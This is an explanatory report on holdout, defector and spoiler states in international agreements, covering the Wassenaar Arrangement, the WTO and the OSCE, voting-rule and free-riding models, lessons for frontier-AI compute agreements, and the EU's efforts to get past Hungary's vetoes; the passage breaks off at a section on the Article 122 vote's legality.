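# Holdout and spoiler members in AI safety coalitions: precedents, remedies and lessons for compute agreements

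## What are holdouts, defectors, spoilers and proxy members?

An international agreement generally binds only the states that consent to it, and many agreements can be changed only if every member consents. One is the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose 42 member states, including Russia, draw up common lists of arms and sensitive civilian technology and license their export. Russia has vetoed updates to the lists since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' briefing *EU updates dual-use control list*. The blocked items include chipmaking equipment and advanced computing circuits, which the European Union put on its own list in September 2025, according to WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025).

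Critics call Russia a spoiler in the Wassenaar Arrangement, but the term is a judgement, usually made by an opponent. According to *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the Russian government sees its seat as a mark of international standing and a safeguard against the group turning on it, and its veto as protection for its economy and security.

### Four kinds of difficult member

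A holdout is a state that declines to join an agreement or withholds consent the others need. Many states remain outside the 2013 Arms Trade Treaty, which sets common standards for arms exports. They include key suppliers and buyers of arms, according to *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a 2025 survey by the Stockholm institute SIPRI. A state outside an agreement may still act in line with its rules. Taiwan, for example, is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement but applies similar export controls.

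A defector is a member that breaks rules it has accepted. SIPRI found clear evidence in 2025 of arms reaching Libya and Yemen despite United Nations embargoes, and of banned exports from North Korea to Russia. Those embargoes bind every UN member, so the governments involved were breaking an existing duty. Defectors therefore have reason to hide what they do, while a holdout can refuse in public because it promised nothing.

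A spoiler is a member that uses its rights inside a body, above all its veto, to stop the body working, often without breaking any rule. The Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO), in effect its court of appeal, cannot work without judges. WTO members appoint the judges by consensus, so any one member can block an appointment. In April 2025 a group of 130 members proposed for the 86th time that appointments begin, and the United States blocked the proposal, as it had the previous 85 (Van den Bossche, 2025, *In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision-Making*). US administrations of both parties have complained that the judges exceeded their mandate. Van den Bossche, who once chaired the Appellate Body, regards the blocking as an abuse.

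A proxy member serves an outside rival by voting, leaking or passing on goods on its behalf. Opponents of Viktor Orbán's Hungarian government accused it of this over its vetoes on EU policy towards Russia. Proxies are the hardest of the four to identify, because a proxy's veto looks the same as a spoiler's. Proving that a member is a proxy takes evidence of a link, such as instructions, payments or leaked papers, because two governments can want the same outcome without one working for the other.

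All four terms describe conduct under a particular agreement, and several can apply to the same state. Russia's Wassenaar partners see it as a spoiler, and it acts as a defector when it takes arms from North Korea.

### Consensus, unanimity and majority

How much harm one member can do depends first on the voting rule. Under consensus, a decision passes if nobody objects. The OSCE, a security organisation of 57 states in Europe, Central Asia and North America, defines consensus this way. The WTO's version is looser, since only a formal objection from a member present at the meeting counts. *Challenges in the OSCE* (2017), from the Helsinki Commission, a US government body, distinguishes consensus from unanimity, which implies a vote in favour from each member. In the EU, however, an abstention does not prevent a unanimous decision. Under consensus, a government that dislikes a proposal but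 does not want a fight can stay silent or stay away and let the others proceed.

The *EU Submission on WTO Reform* attributes the WTO's paralysis to members who treat the two rules as the same thing. Its suggested remedies include constructive abstention, in which a state stands aside without stopping the rest, and measures that make blocking more politically damaging. None of these helps against a state that is determined to object, because either rule gives it a veto.

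A qualified majority is a voting threshold set above one half. In the EU it is usually 55% of the member states, together holding 65% of the population, so 15 of the 27 governments can pass a measure if their countries have enough people. Members of the OSCE's Parliamentary Assembly have suggested a threshold much closer to consensus for the OSCE, requiring 90% of the states, which must also provide 90% of the budget. Up to five of the 57 members could then be overruled, but any state that paid more than a tenth of the budget would keep its veto.

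Consensus minus one means that members can adopt a decision despite the objection of the state it concerns. The CSCE, the conference that later became the OSCE, accepted this in its Prague Document of 1992 for "clear, gross and uncorrected violations" of its commitments. It allowed only political steps, and only outside the territory of the state concerned. According to the OSCE's *Serbia and Montenegro suspended as a participating State*, members have used the rule once, to suspend Yugoslavia in 1992. Yugoslavia returned in November 2000. Its government had protested, in a text that the United Nations circulated, that absolute consensus set the conference apart from other institutions, and that the new formula denied Yugoslavia a say on crises in its own territory. The rule overrides only one state's objection, so a single ally of the accused state can still prevent a decision.

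States that cannot change a voting rule may act outside it through minilateral action, in which a small group of willing states acts instead of the full membership. In September 2024, for example, the United States began to exempt exports of certain advanced technologies from individual licences if the destination country had equivalent controls. Eleven countries had adopted or announced such controls. "Wassenaar minus one", the phrase officials use for going on without Russia, also refers to minilateral action and is unrelated to the OSCE's voting rule, despite its name.

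### Stedman's three types of spoiler

The political scientist Stephen John Stedman published the best-known typology of spoilers in 1997, for peace processes in civil wars. *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes* (2000) applies it to five cases from the 1990s. Stedman defines spoilers as leaders and parties who see an emerging peace as a threat to their power, outlook or interests and who use violence to undermine it. They exist only once at least two warring parties have publicly committed to a pact. Spoilers who sign the pact and then fail to carry it out could more plainly be called defectors, while those who stay out and attack are armed holdouts.

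Stedman sorts spoilers by what they want and how firmly they want it. A limited spoiler has bounded aims, such as redress of a grievance, a share of power, or safety for its followers, though it may refuse to bargain over them. He suggests inducement, which means meeting the spoiler's demand with protection if it acts from fear, benefits if it complains of unfairness, or recognition if it claims justice. Inducement can work only if the other parties can accept what the spoiler wants.

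A greedy spoiler expands its aims when it expects few losses and little risk, and scales them back when it expects more. Concessions alone encourage it to demand more, while punishment alone ignores the real security needs it may have. Stedman therefore recommends long-term socialisation, in which the custodians of the peace (the outside states and organisations that oversee it) set norms of acceptable behaviour, reward and punish the spoiler by those norms, and keep trying to persuade it of the norms' value.

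A total spoiler wants exclusive power and does not revise that aim, whatever the consequences. Inducements strengthen it, and so do threats that nobody carries out. That leaves coercion, either by defeating the spoiler or by what Stedman calls the departing-train strategy. In that strategy, the custodians of the peace process reject the spoiler's demands as illegitimate, set a date, as they did for the election in Cambodia, and go ahead whether or not the spoiler joins. They also try to deprive it of money and weapons.

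| Party | Stedman's type | Main strategy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RENAMO, Mozambique | Limited | Inducement and socialisation | Accepted electoral defeat and disarmed |
| UNITA, Angola | Greedy | Inducement | Returned to war in 1992; about 300,000 people died |
| State of Cambodia (the incumbent government) | Greedy | Inducement | Gained strength against its opponents |
| Khmer Rouge, Cambodia | Total | Departing train | Lost strength; the peace process went on without it |
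| CDR, Rwanda | Total | Threat of UN withdrawal | Launched a genocide that killed over 800,000 |

The pattern fits the theory, since each failure followed a strategy that Stedman thinks wrong for that type of spoiler. But there are only five cases, the UN was the main custodian in all of them, and Stedman used them both to refine the scheme and to test it. He calls the findings provisional. The scheme's weak point is diagnosing a spoiler's type. In Rwanda in 1994, analysts could not agree whether President Habyarimana was an extremist who was stalling or a pragmatist constrained by extremists, and the two readings called for different responses. An article summarised in GSDRC's *Peace building and spoilers* also argues that the peace process itself can encourage spoiling if it is imposed or badly conceived.

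Parts of the scheme carry over well to states in a standing body. The difference between a government that wants one thing and a government that demands more after each concession is as real in a trade council as in a civil war. It may matter even more in a council, because the members meet again next year and have all seen what the last veto achieved. Stedman's observation that custodians tend to offer inducements by default, before they have worked out whom they are dealing with, is also useful here. The departing train fairly describes what the EU did when it listed the items that Russia had blocked.

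The category of total spoiler is a poor fit for a government that uses its veto. Such a government usually wants the body to survive, because the veto is worth having only while the body matters. It is also exercising a right that the other members gave it, which is never true of violence against a peace process. Finally, a standing body seldom has a custodian above its members, so they have to judge one another with their own interests at stake. Wassenaar has no procedure for expulsion, and any attempt to expel a member would need the agreement of all 42 states, including the accused.

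### Telling dissent from spoiling

Every veto frustrates somebody, so frustration is poor evidence of bad faith. Four questions are more useful, though their answers can conflict.

One test is whether the objection concerns the matter under decision. The NUS Centre for International Law in Singapore suggests that a WTO member that blocks consensus should have to give reasons that concern the issue being decided, so that it cannot use the block to extract concessions elsewhere. This test can be hard to apply. In February 2024, 126 WTO members, more than three quarters of the total and 90 of them developing countries, asked to add an agreement on easing foreign investment to the organisation's rulebook. It would have bound only those who joined it, but India refused. India opposes negotiations that the whole membership has not approved, and it will not take up new subjects until members deal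 with the older Doha agenda in a way that serves developing countries. Van den Bossche treats both grievances as unrelated to the decision. The second is a demand about other talks, but the first concerns the decision itself, which was whether a subgroup could write its own agreement into WTO law.

Van den Bossche argues that objections to procedure deserve more suspicion, because adopting an agenda or choosing a chair doesn't add to any member's obligations. The United States once blocked the agenda of a WTO meeting, which denied Venezuela a panel to hear its complaint about US trade restrictions. The US government said it was stopping the Maduro government from undermining US sanctions.

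Concessions can also show whether anything would satisfy an objector. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes a long night of bargaining in November 2026 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty body that works by consensus. Most states wanted to negotiate a binding protocol on autonomous weapons. To win over Russia and the United States, they retreated to an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements, and then to a text that left the instrument's legal force open. Russia reportedly still objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of "prohibitions and restrictions". The states finally agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument, and dropped the prohibitions from the text. Løvold favours a treaty and the account reflects that, but the sequence of drafts suggests that Russia would not have accepted any real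 mandate to negotiate. The head of its delegation reportedly said that he had no instructions to agree to one. That rules out haggling as the explanation, but it does not establish bad faith, because a government that sincerely believed existing law to be sufficient would have refused the same drafts.

A state's record on earlier promises helps to distinguish a hard bargainer from one that signs for tactical reasons. RENAMO stalled and threatened to return to war but eventually disarmed, while the Khmer Rouge signed the Paris accords and then refused to demobilise. But such records are thin in bodies without inspectors. NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a profile by a non-proliferation organisation, notes that the group is voluntary and has no formal mechanism to enforce compliance, so members have to rely largely on their own intelligence.

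If a veto harms the state that casts it and benefits a rival of the group, the other members have reason to check whether that state is a proxy. Stedman's advice on patrons applies here, since he considers them the biggest liability in dealing with a spoiler and also a possible source of leverage over it. But a rival's gain proves little by itself. African, Caribbean and Pacific states call the WTO's consensus rule non-negotiable because it protects the smallest and poorest members. The same rule also lets the United States keep the Appellate Body empty, yet nobody takes those states for American proxies.

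Whoever applies these tests is usually a party to the dispute. When a group of WTO members proposed "responsible consensus" in 2024, Türkiye pointed out that nobody knew how the conditions would work in practice. The United States supported the idea and suggested starting with procedural questions, but continued to block the appointment of judges. China suggested that a member that blocks a decision should have to give clear and convincing reasons and keep talking to the others, with a third party mediating when an overwhelming majority is in favour. This would avoid the need to judge the member's motives.

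### Why AI raises the problem

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models, and the chips that supply it. They measure a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. The largest runs exceed 10^25 FLOP, or ten trillion trillion, and occupy many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Few companies can make the chips. Nvidia, an American firm, designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced ones, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that sells the machines that print their finest patterns. Each of these stages of the supply chain is a chokepoint, meaning that the few firms or states that control it can deny it to others. An agreement to control the chips would therefore need only a handful of members, but it could hardly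 work without any one of them. For this reason, Chen and Tozzi (2026), in *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, call on the United States to rally its partners to keep such equipment from China.

An agreement to limit the models themselves would have the opposite weakness. A single outside developer with enough chips might build the system that members had agreed not to build, and profit from their restraint. Trained models are also files that people can copy and carry across borders. Going ahead without a holdout is a sound strategy when the holdout can do little harm from outside. For frontier AI, that depends on how much compute the holdout can get, and so on whether the few states that control the chips keep cooperating.

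## Why do agreements give every member a veto, and why do states stay out?

No court or police force can make a government carry out a decision it voted against. If it ignores the result, the other members can do little except refuse to work with it in future. A voting rule therefore holds only if each member does better by obeying it than by defecting, even when it loses a vote. This is largely why so many international bodies give every member a veto.

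*Self-Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (Maggi and Morelli, 2006) turns this argument into an economic model. A group of states faces a series of proposals, each of which benefits every member equally, but only if all take part. The cost of taking part is lower than the benefit for some members and higher for others, and no state knows in advance whether it will gain or lose from a future proposal. Under unanimity the group acts only when every member gains, so no member has a reason to defect. Under majority voting the group usually gains more in total, but the members who lose have to act against their own interest. They will do so only if future cooperation is worth more to them than what they would save by defecting now.

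In the 2003 working version, Maggi and Morelli give an example with two states, a benefit of 1 and a cost of either 0.5 or 1.2. Suppose the two costs are equally likely. If either state can commit both, each gains 0.2 per round on average. If both have to agree, each gains only 0.125. But a high-cost state loses 0.2 whenever the other commits it. It can avoid that loss by defecting, though defecting ends all later cooperation. It will obey only if it gives the next round at least half as much weight as the present one. If both states are less patient than that, the veto is the best rule they can sustain, although it wastes more than a third of the possible gain.

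In the model, majority voting suits groups whose governments are stable, meet often, have similar interests and can compensate the losers. Maggi and Morelli also find that a group may do best to require unanimity on high-stakes questions and a majority on the rest, much as the EU does. *Optimal Voting Rules for International Organizations* (2020) uses a later model of the same kind to derive unequal voting weights, which in some cases resemble the distribution of voting power in the United Nations.

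The assumption that states cannot foresee which side of a vote they will be on is weakest for groups that contain rivals. Russia can predict its position on most proposals to restrict chipmaking equipment. A state that expects to lose regularly has little future gain to offset its losses, so it will not give up its veto.

### The price of a veto

Suppose that each of the 42 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement has a 2% chance of blocking any given proposal, independently of the others. The chance that nobody blocks it is 0.98^42, or about 43%. If each member has a 5% chance of blocking, this falls to about 12%. A rule that let the group override a lone objector would raise these chances to about 79% and 37%.

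Real objections are not independent, because allies tend to dislike the same proposals, and a government with doubts may keep quiet if it knows that another will take the blame for blocking. This makes agreement more likely than the calculation suggests. If all 42 members always took the same position, a 2% blocking rate would mean agreement 98% of the time. But objections also concentrate in particular states. If one member always refuses, agreement is impossible however willing the other 41 are, and this is closer to what has happened at Wassenaar since 2022. Diplomats also avoid proposing measures that they expect somebody to block, so a count of vetoes understates how much the rule prevents.

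### Why staying out can pay

Staying out of an agreement is often better for a state than joining with a veto, because many agreements produce benefits that also reach non-members. When some states pay to cut air pollution, for example, others can enjoy the cleaner air without contributing, which economists call free-riding.

In *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998), the economist Scott Barrett models how far free-riding limits a treaty. In a small example with 20 identical states, each state that acts, for instance by cutting pollution, pays 10 and gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 3. A state acting alone would lose 7, so without a treaty none acts. If all 20 acted, each would gain 50.

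Suppose some of the states sign a treaty and decide together whether to act. Three signatories would do nothing, because each would pay 10 to receive 9. Four would act, because each would pay 10 to receive 12.

| States in the treaty | Gain of each member | Gain of each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 (they do not act) | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 19 | 47 | 57 |
| 20 | 50 | none outside |

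The treaty is stable at four members. If one left, the other three would stop acting and the leaver's gain would fall from 2 to zero. A fifth member would do better by leaving, because it would get 12 outside the treaty and 5 inside. With four members, the 20 states together gain 200 of a possible 1,000.

Every state would rather be one of the 16 outsiders. Barrett shows that if states choose in turn, the early ones all stay out and the last four have to sign. This gives a government a reason to refuse early and convincingly, even if it does not oppose the treaty's aim.

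In the model, the stable number of members is the smallest whole number above the cost divided by the benefit. If the benefit in the example falls from 3 to 0.6, the stable treaty grows to 17 of the 20 states, but full cooperation is then worth only 40 in total. Barrett concludes that nearly universal treaties are possible mainly where there is little to gain from them.

The finding that stable coalitions are small depends on simplifications, especially the assumption that states are identical. Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, note that the consensus on small coalitions rests on particular numerical forms of the model. In the model in *Self-Enforcing Environmental Agreements and International Trade*, countries trade fuel and goods, and stable coalitions can be significantly larger. The basic temptation to free-ride does not depend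 on those details.

### Benefits that only members receive

The result changes if each state that signs and acts receives an extra benefit that outsiders cannot have. With all 20 states inside, a member gets 50 plus the extra, while a state that leaves gets 57 from the other 19 states' actions. Staying is at least as good as leaving once the extra is worth 7, which is the 10 that a state loses by acting minus the 3 that it gains from its own action. This threshold is the same for 20 states or 200. With an extra of 5, a state would get 55 inside and 57 outside, so full membership would not last. A penalty on outsiders works equally well, because only the gap between inside and outside matters.

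The economist William Nordhaus proposed such a gap for climate policy in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Members would agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. Nordhaus tested 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff in a model with 15 regions. With no tariff, no region joined at any carbon price tested.

For example, with a carbon price of $25 per ton, the other rich countries already inside and no tariff on outsiders, joining leaves the United States $8.2 billion a year worse off than staying out. With a 4% tariff on outsiders, joining leaves it $44.1 billion better off, because it would pay the tariff as an outsider and collect it as a member.

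The more an agreement demands, the stronger the inducement to join must be. A 3% tariff is enough to secure all the possible gains at a carbon price of $25, but a price of $50 needs a tariff of about 5%. At $100, even a 10% tariff does not bring in every region. At medium tariffs, a $100 target produces a lower average carbon price than a $50 target, because most regions prefer to pay the tariff. Joining also costs some regions more than others, and some states stay out because the common terms are a bad deal for them. Across the 40 combinations that included a tariff, Canada joined in 88% and the EU in 83%, but South Africa, whose economy emits a lot of carbon for its size, joined in only 45%.

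Nordhaus assumes that outsiders do not retaliate, which is optimistic. He proposes amending trade law to allow the tariffs and forbid retaliation. But WTO members normally change its rules by consensus, so the states facing the tariffs could block the amendment.

### What the Montreal Protocol's trade limits achieved

The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the best-known treaty with a penalty of this kind. *Article 4*, as published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), required parties to ban imports of the main chemicals from non-parties from 1990 and exports to them from 1993. Parties also had to ban imports of products containing the chemicals, such as those on an agreed list, and stop subsidising exports of equipment for making them. A state that has not accepted the controls on a particular chemical counts as a non-party for that chemical,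 which makes the rules harder to evade and extends the pressure to later amendments. A non-party can keep trading if a meeting of the parties finds that it fully complies with the controls. This makes the penalty easier to defend, because it depends more on a state's conduct than on whether it has signed.

Nearly every country has joined the Montreal Protocol. *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic* counts 151 new parties since the protocol took effect in 1989, and 19 amendments between 1990 and 2018. Barrett credits the threat of trade sanctions with deterring free-riders. Other researchers dispute that the trade limits made joining more attractive, and other factors were at work at the same time. Some companies that had lobbied against the protocol developed profitable substitutes and then campaigned for stricter rules. Barrett also argues that the benefits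 of a ban were so large that every industrial country would have wanted one even if no other country acted. On that view, the trade limits mattered mainly for poorer countries and for stopping factories from moving to non-parties.

The same paper also finds that, among 647 environmental agreements, those with more trade restrictions gain more members and more amendments. This is a correlation, and negotiators may put trade restrictions into treaties that would have grown anyway. The mechanism is easier to see in the tuna trade. Members of the Atlantic tuna convention restricted imports of fish caught by ships registered in non-member countries, and the shipowners pressed those countries' governments to join. Belize, Honduras, Panama, Sierra Leone, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines reformed their fisheries and joined.

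### Does good compliance show that a treaty works?

Once states have joined, they mostly keep their promises. The legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, leading figures in what critics call the managerial school, concluded that treaties rarely need enforcement. They argued that states usually break rules because the text is ambiguous, they lack the means to comply, or circumstances have changed. The remedies are better dispute settlement, technical and financial help, and openness about what each state is doing. Sanctions are expensive and political, and mostly only great powers can use them.

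In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accept that compliance is high but reject the managerial conclusion drawn from it. They compare the managerial argument to judging a school orchestra by counting its wrong notes. States can keep compliance high by choosing easier treaties, just as an orchestra that stops rehearsing can keep its mistakes low by choosing easier pieces. The better measure is depth, meaning how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

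Deeper treaties need stronger punishments because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of cooperating. In one model of two countries with tariffs of 100%, a threat to suspend the agreement for two periods can sustain a 5% cut. Even a threat to suspend it forever sustains a cut of only about 37%.

The history of arms control gives this some support. SALT II, the American-Soviet treaty of 1979, let the number of land-based missiles with multiple warheads rise by 40%, and its limits closely matched what both sides already planned. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s required much more of its members, and they broke it. The United States built two aircraft carriers about 3,000 tons over the limit, and Japan violated the rules systematically and often in secret. Downs and colleagues also doubt that the Montreal Protocol required much change, noting that most of the emissions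 cuts came before states ratified it.

The managerial school can answer with the rules on oil pollution from tankers. For more than 20 years, tanker operators ignored limits on how much oil they could discharge at sea. After 1978, new rules required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, which inspectors could easily check, and compliance became almost perfect. Managerialists see this as evidence for openness and good design. Downs and colleagues reply that ports could now detain ships without the right certificate, which cost the owner about $20,000 a day. The case supports both sides, because detention would have been useless if inspectors could not see the violation.

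Downs and colleagues concede that treaties at the end of the Cold War made deep cuts in nuclear and conventional forces without enforcement provisions, although the collapse of Soviet power may explain these treaties. They also grant that changes in technology, prices and ideas have produced more cooperation than dispute settlement and enforcement combined. Their case against the managerial school is therefore strongest for treaties that require states to give up something they still want.

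Barrett thinks both sides should focus on getting states to join and stay, rather than on cheating. In the example with 20 states, every signatory keeps its word, but the treaty still has only four members. The worst a cheating member can do is behave as if it had left, so a threat strong enough to keep states from leaving will also keep them from cheating. International law requires states to honour the treaties they sign, but no norm requires them to sign.

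Early compliance figures for an AI agreement would therefore reveal little, because states would easily keep to a limit on training runs if it were set above anything their companies planned to attempt. Downs and colleagues suggest that a smaller group may be able to set and enforce a stricter standard, so negotiators may have to choose between wide membership and strict limits.

### When one refusal cancels everyone's benefit

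In Barrett's example, each state that stays out reduces the benefit a little. Other goods, which economists call weakest-link goods, depend on the least that anyone contributes. For example, a sea wall around an island protects it only as well as its lowest section. Collective action in Maggi and Morelli's model likewise fails unless everyone takes part. They give the example of a customs union that raises its outer tariff. If one member keeps the old rate, goods can enter through that member and move on to the rest.

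States cannot free-ride in such cases, because no state benefits unless all of them contribute. Suppose the 20 states each pay 10 as before, but receive 60 only if all of them act. Each gains 50 if everyone acts, and a state that leaves gets nothing, so any state that wants the good will contribute if it trusts the others to do so.

A state that does not want the good has far more power, however. In the original example, when one of the 20 members leaves, the other 19 lose 3 each, or 57 in total. In the weakest-link version they lose 950 in total. They would rationally pay up to that amount to keep the state in, even if its real objection were worth only 10. Maggi and Morelli point out that payments also tempt supporters to pretend to object. A second holdout could also demand the same 950. Going ahead without the holdout can work for an ordinary public good, but it achieves nothing in the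 weakest-link version.

### Is frontier AI a weakest-link case?

The reasons depend on what an agreement is meant to provide. A ban on building a particular kind of dangerous system, or an agreement to keep a dangerous model's files secret, is close to a weakest-link good, because one capable outsider can defeat it.

If the aim is to make accidents rarer, each participant helps. Suppose, for illustration, that five developers each have a 2% chance of a serious accident in a year, and that common safety rules cut this to 0.5%. The chance of at least one accident is 9.6% if nobody follows the rules, 2.5% if all five do, and 3.9% if one refuses. One refusal therefore loses only about a fifth of the gain, and an agreement among the other four would still be well worth having. The case for a partial agreement is even stronger for shared testing methods and incident warnings, because members can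 use them whoever else joins and can withhold some of them from outsiders.

Even a ban is a weakest-link good only among states that could build the system. A country without large data centres cannot undo the benefit of the others' restraint by refusing to sign, unless it hosts a foreign developer that can get the chips. Members also benefit only until an outsider catches up, so they gain almost nothing if that takes three months rather than three years.

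The few states that have large amounts of compute or control a chokepoint in its supply would therefore hold the bargaining power over a frontier-AI agreement. Requiring consensus among all signatories would give similar power to states that could do little harm by staying out. Access to chips might also be the exclusive benefit for members that Barrett's example requires, if the states controlling the supply agreed on whom to refuse.

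## How did the EU get past a government that kept using its veto?

Under Viktor Orbán, prime minister from 2010 until May 2026, Hungary blocked more EU decisions than any other member. The other governments tried four ways to get past him. They opened a case that could have suspended Hungary's vote, withheld EU money, moved one decision to a treaty article that requires only a majority, and arranged a loan to Ukraine without Hungary's backing. The last two got results, though a Hungarian veto still delayed the loan by two months.

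A single government cannot veto most EU laws. National ministers, meeting as the Council of the EU, pass about 80% of them by qualified majority, according to *The unanimity trap* (Heinz and Batista Cabanas, 2026). Unanimity remains the rule for foreign policy, defence, the admission of new members, treaty changes and parts of the budget.

### How often did Hungary block decisions?

The main research count of national vetoes comes from Michal Ovádek, a political scientist at University College London. His list, in *euverse*, an online collection of data on EU institutions, covers vetoes since 2010 and is compiled by hand from the public record. It had reached 48 vetoes by March 2026, according to Heinz and Batista Cabanas. Hungary cast 21 of them (44%), Poland seven, and Greece, the Netherlands and Austria two each.

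Hungary's vetoes became more frequent. Ovádek (2025) counted 18 between 2011 and March 2025, half of them since October 2023. The count covers only vetoes that became public, and it gives a blocked statement the same weight as a blocked loan. It also leaves out threats, which Ovádek argues often led other member states to accommodate Hungary's demands or compensate it, for example by paying out funds they would otherwise have withheld.

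### Article 7: the power to suspend a vote

Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union lets the members suspend some of a state's rights, including its vote in the Council, if it seriously and persistently breaches values such as democracy and the rule of law. The procedure has three steps:

1. The Commission (the EU's executive), the elected European Parliament or a third of the member states asks the Council to find a clear risk of a serious breach. Four-fifths of the other members must agree, and Parliament must consent.
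2. The heads of government, meeting as the European Council, find that a serious and persistent breach exists. All of them must agree except the leader of the accused state, who has no vote.
3. The Council suspends the state's rights by qualified majority.

Suspension needs only a qualified majority in the Council, but the Council cannot vote on it until 26 governments have agreed that there is a breach.

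Parliament opened the case against Hungary in 2018 over the courts, corruption, media freedom and the rights of minorities and migrants. Ministers had held nine formal hearings by November 2025, according to bne IntelliNews' *EU commissioner says EC still shares concerns that triggered Article 7 procedure* (2025). But Telex's *EP condemns Hungarian government's "deliberate and systematic efforts"* (2025) reports that the Council had neither advanced nor ended the case.

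The need for unanimity at the second step explains much of the delay. Poland's government faced its own Article 7 case, which the Commission had opened in 2017, and it and Hungary's government promised to protect each other. After Polish voters replaced that government in 2023, Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, opposed punishing Hungary. One ally was enough to protect the accused government, as under the OSCE's consensus-minus-one rule.

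Orbán's party rejected the accusations. Kinga Gál, a Hungarian member of the European Parliament, called the procedure a "political witch-hunt" against a country defending its sovereignty and borders, according to *EU Parliament Condemns Hungary for Protecting Its National Sovereignty—Again* in The European Conservative, an outlet sympathetic to Orbán.

On 12 April 2026 the Tisza party of Péter Magyar, a former Orbán ally, won 141 of the 199 seats in Hungary's parliament. Magyar took office on 9 May. The European Parliament can withdraw its Article 7 case against Hungary by a two-thirds majority, which is 480 of its 719 members according to *MEPs on track to end article 7 'nuclear option' against Hungary* (Genovese, 2026). The centre-right EPP group, to which Tisza belongs, wants the case closed. The Socialists want more democratic reforms first, and *Socialists put brakes on Hungary's bid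 to end EU rule-of-law scrutiny* (Euronews, 2026) links the decision to bargaining over Parliament's mid-term reshuffle. Tineke Strik, the Dutch member in charge of the case, expects to report in early 2027.

Strik's checklist includes a 2021 law that restricts children's access to portrayals of homosexuality and gender transition. The new government had not repealed it when Genovese wrote. Poland's case ended in 2024, also after a change of government. The other states never voted on sanctions against either country, and voters removed both governments.

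### Withholding money

Since 2021 the Council has been able to suspend payments to a member by qualified majority if breaches of the rule of law put the EU budget at risk. A single ally cannot block this, because a blocking minority takes at least four states. In December 2022 the Council suspended about €6.3 billion of Hungary's regional funds. The EU's pandemic recovery fund has separate conditions, and Hungary could not draw about €10 billion from it until it strengthened its courts and anti-corruption controls. Botsford (2026), in *Hungary's 'second return to Europe' is a boost for EU project*, puts the total withheld at €17 billion, and other estimates reach about €18 billion.

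These rules protect the budget, so the EU could not lawfully use them to punish a veto. In practice, funding and vetoes became linked. In December 2023 the Commission released about €10 billion to Hungary, saying the country had met the conditions on judicial independence. The next day the European Council considered opening membership talks with Ukraine, which Orbán had opposed. He left the room, and the other 26 leaders approved the talks.

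The European Parliament sued the Commission over the payment. Its *Existence of a clear risk of a serious breach by Hungary* condemns the "transactional use" of EU funds and regrets that Hungary used its veto to extract concessions on the rule of law. The Finnish Institute of International Affairs (FIIA) is more hopeful, arguing that Hungary repeatedly withdrew its vetoes when the key governments pushed back together. But pressure and payment often came at the same time, so it is hard to tell which of them worked.

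In June 2024 the EU's Court of Justice also fined Hungary €200 million, plus €1 million for every day it continued to ignore a 2020 ruling on asylum seekers. Orbán refused to pay, and the Commission deducted the money from Hungary's EU funds. By the election the daily charges had added up to roughly €670 million, and the government had not changed its asylum policy. The fine punished a breach of EU law and was unrelated to Hungary's vetoes, which the treaties allow.

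None of this stopped Orbán from using the veto, and by Ovádek's count he used it more often after the Council suspended the funds. The money may have had more influence on voters. Magyar campaigned on recovering it, and Hungary stood to lose the recovery funds for good if it missed a deadline at the end of August 2026. But the campaign was also about corruption and Orbán's 16 years in power, so nobody can say how many votes the frozen funds changed.

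The new government acted quickly. By mid-July it had amended the constitution and joined the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which investigates fraud against the EU budget and which Orbán had refused to join. *Hungary* (Wahl, 2026), a chronology of these reforms, cites a warning from the legal scholars John Morijn and Kim Lane Scheppele that the Commission released Poland's money too soon after its 2023 election. They say it should pay Hungary only once the new laws are in force and officials are applying them.

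### Article 122: moving a decision out of reach of the veto

In 2022 the EU froze the assets that Russia's central bank held in Europe, worth about €210 billion. The freeze was a foreign-policy sanction, so all 27 governments had to agree to renew it every six months, and Hungary had threatened to refuse. A single refusal could have let Russia withdraw the money, which the EU hoped to use as security for lending to Ukraine.

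On 12 December 2025 the Council avoided the veto by using Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows it to adopt "measures appropriate to the economic situation" by qualified majority, on a proposal from the Commission and without Parliament. It prohibited transfers of the assets back to Russia, with Hungary and Slovakia voting against. The Council's economic argument was that Russia would spend the money on the war and on covert attacks against member states, further damaging the EU's economy.

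Previously, one government could end the freeze by refusing to renew it. Now the freeze continues until the Commission proposes to lift it and a qualified majority agrees. Kreilinger (2025), in *Article 122 TFEU*, lists the three conditions for lifting it: Russia must end the war, it must pay reparations, and its actions must no longer pose a serious risk to the EU's economy.

Orbán called the step "unlawful" and said it would do irreparable damage to the EU. Belgium, Italy, Bulgaria and Malta voted for it but reportedly recorded in the minutes that it should not set a precedent for avoiding unanimity in foreign policy. Kreilinger warned that the outvoted states might retaliate by vetoing other decisions. Ovádek had already described a wider habit of reclassifying measures so that a majority could pass them, most recently in defence procurement, and thought it was changing the constitutional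 bargain between the members.

### Was the vote legal?

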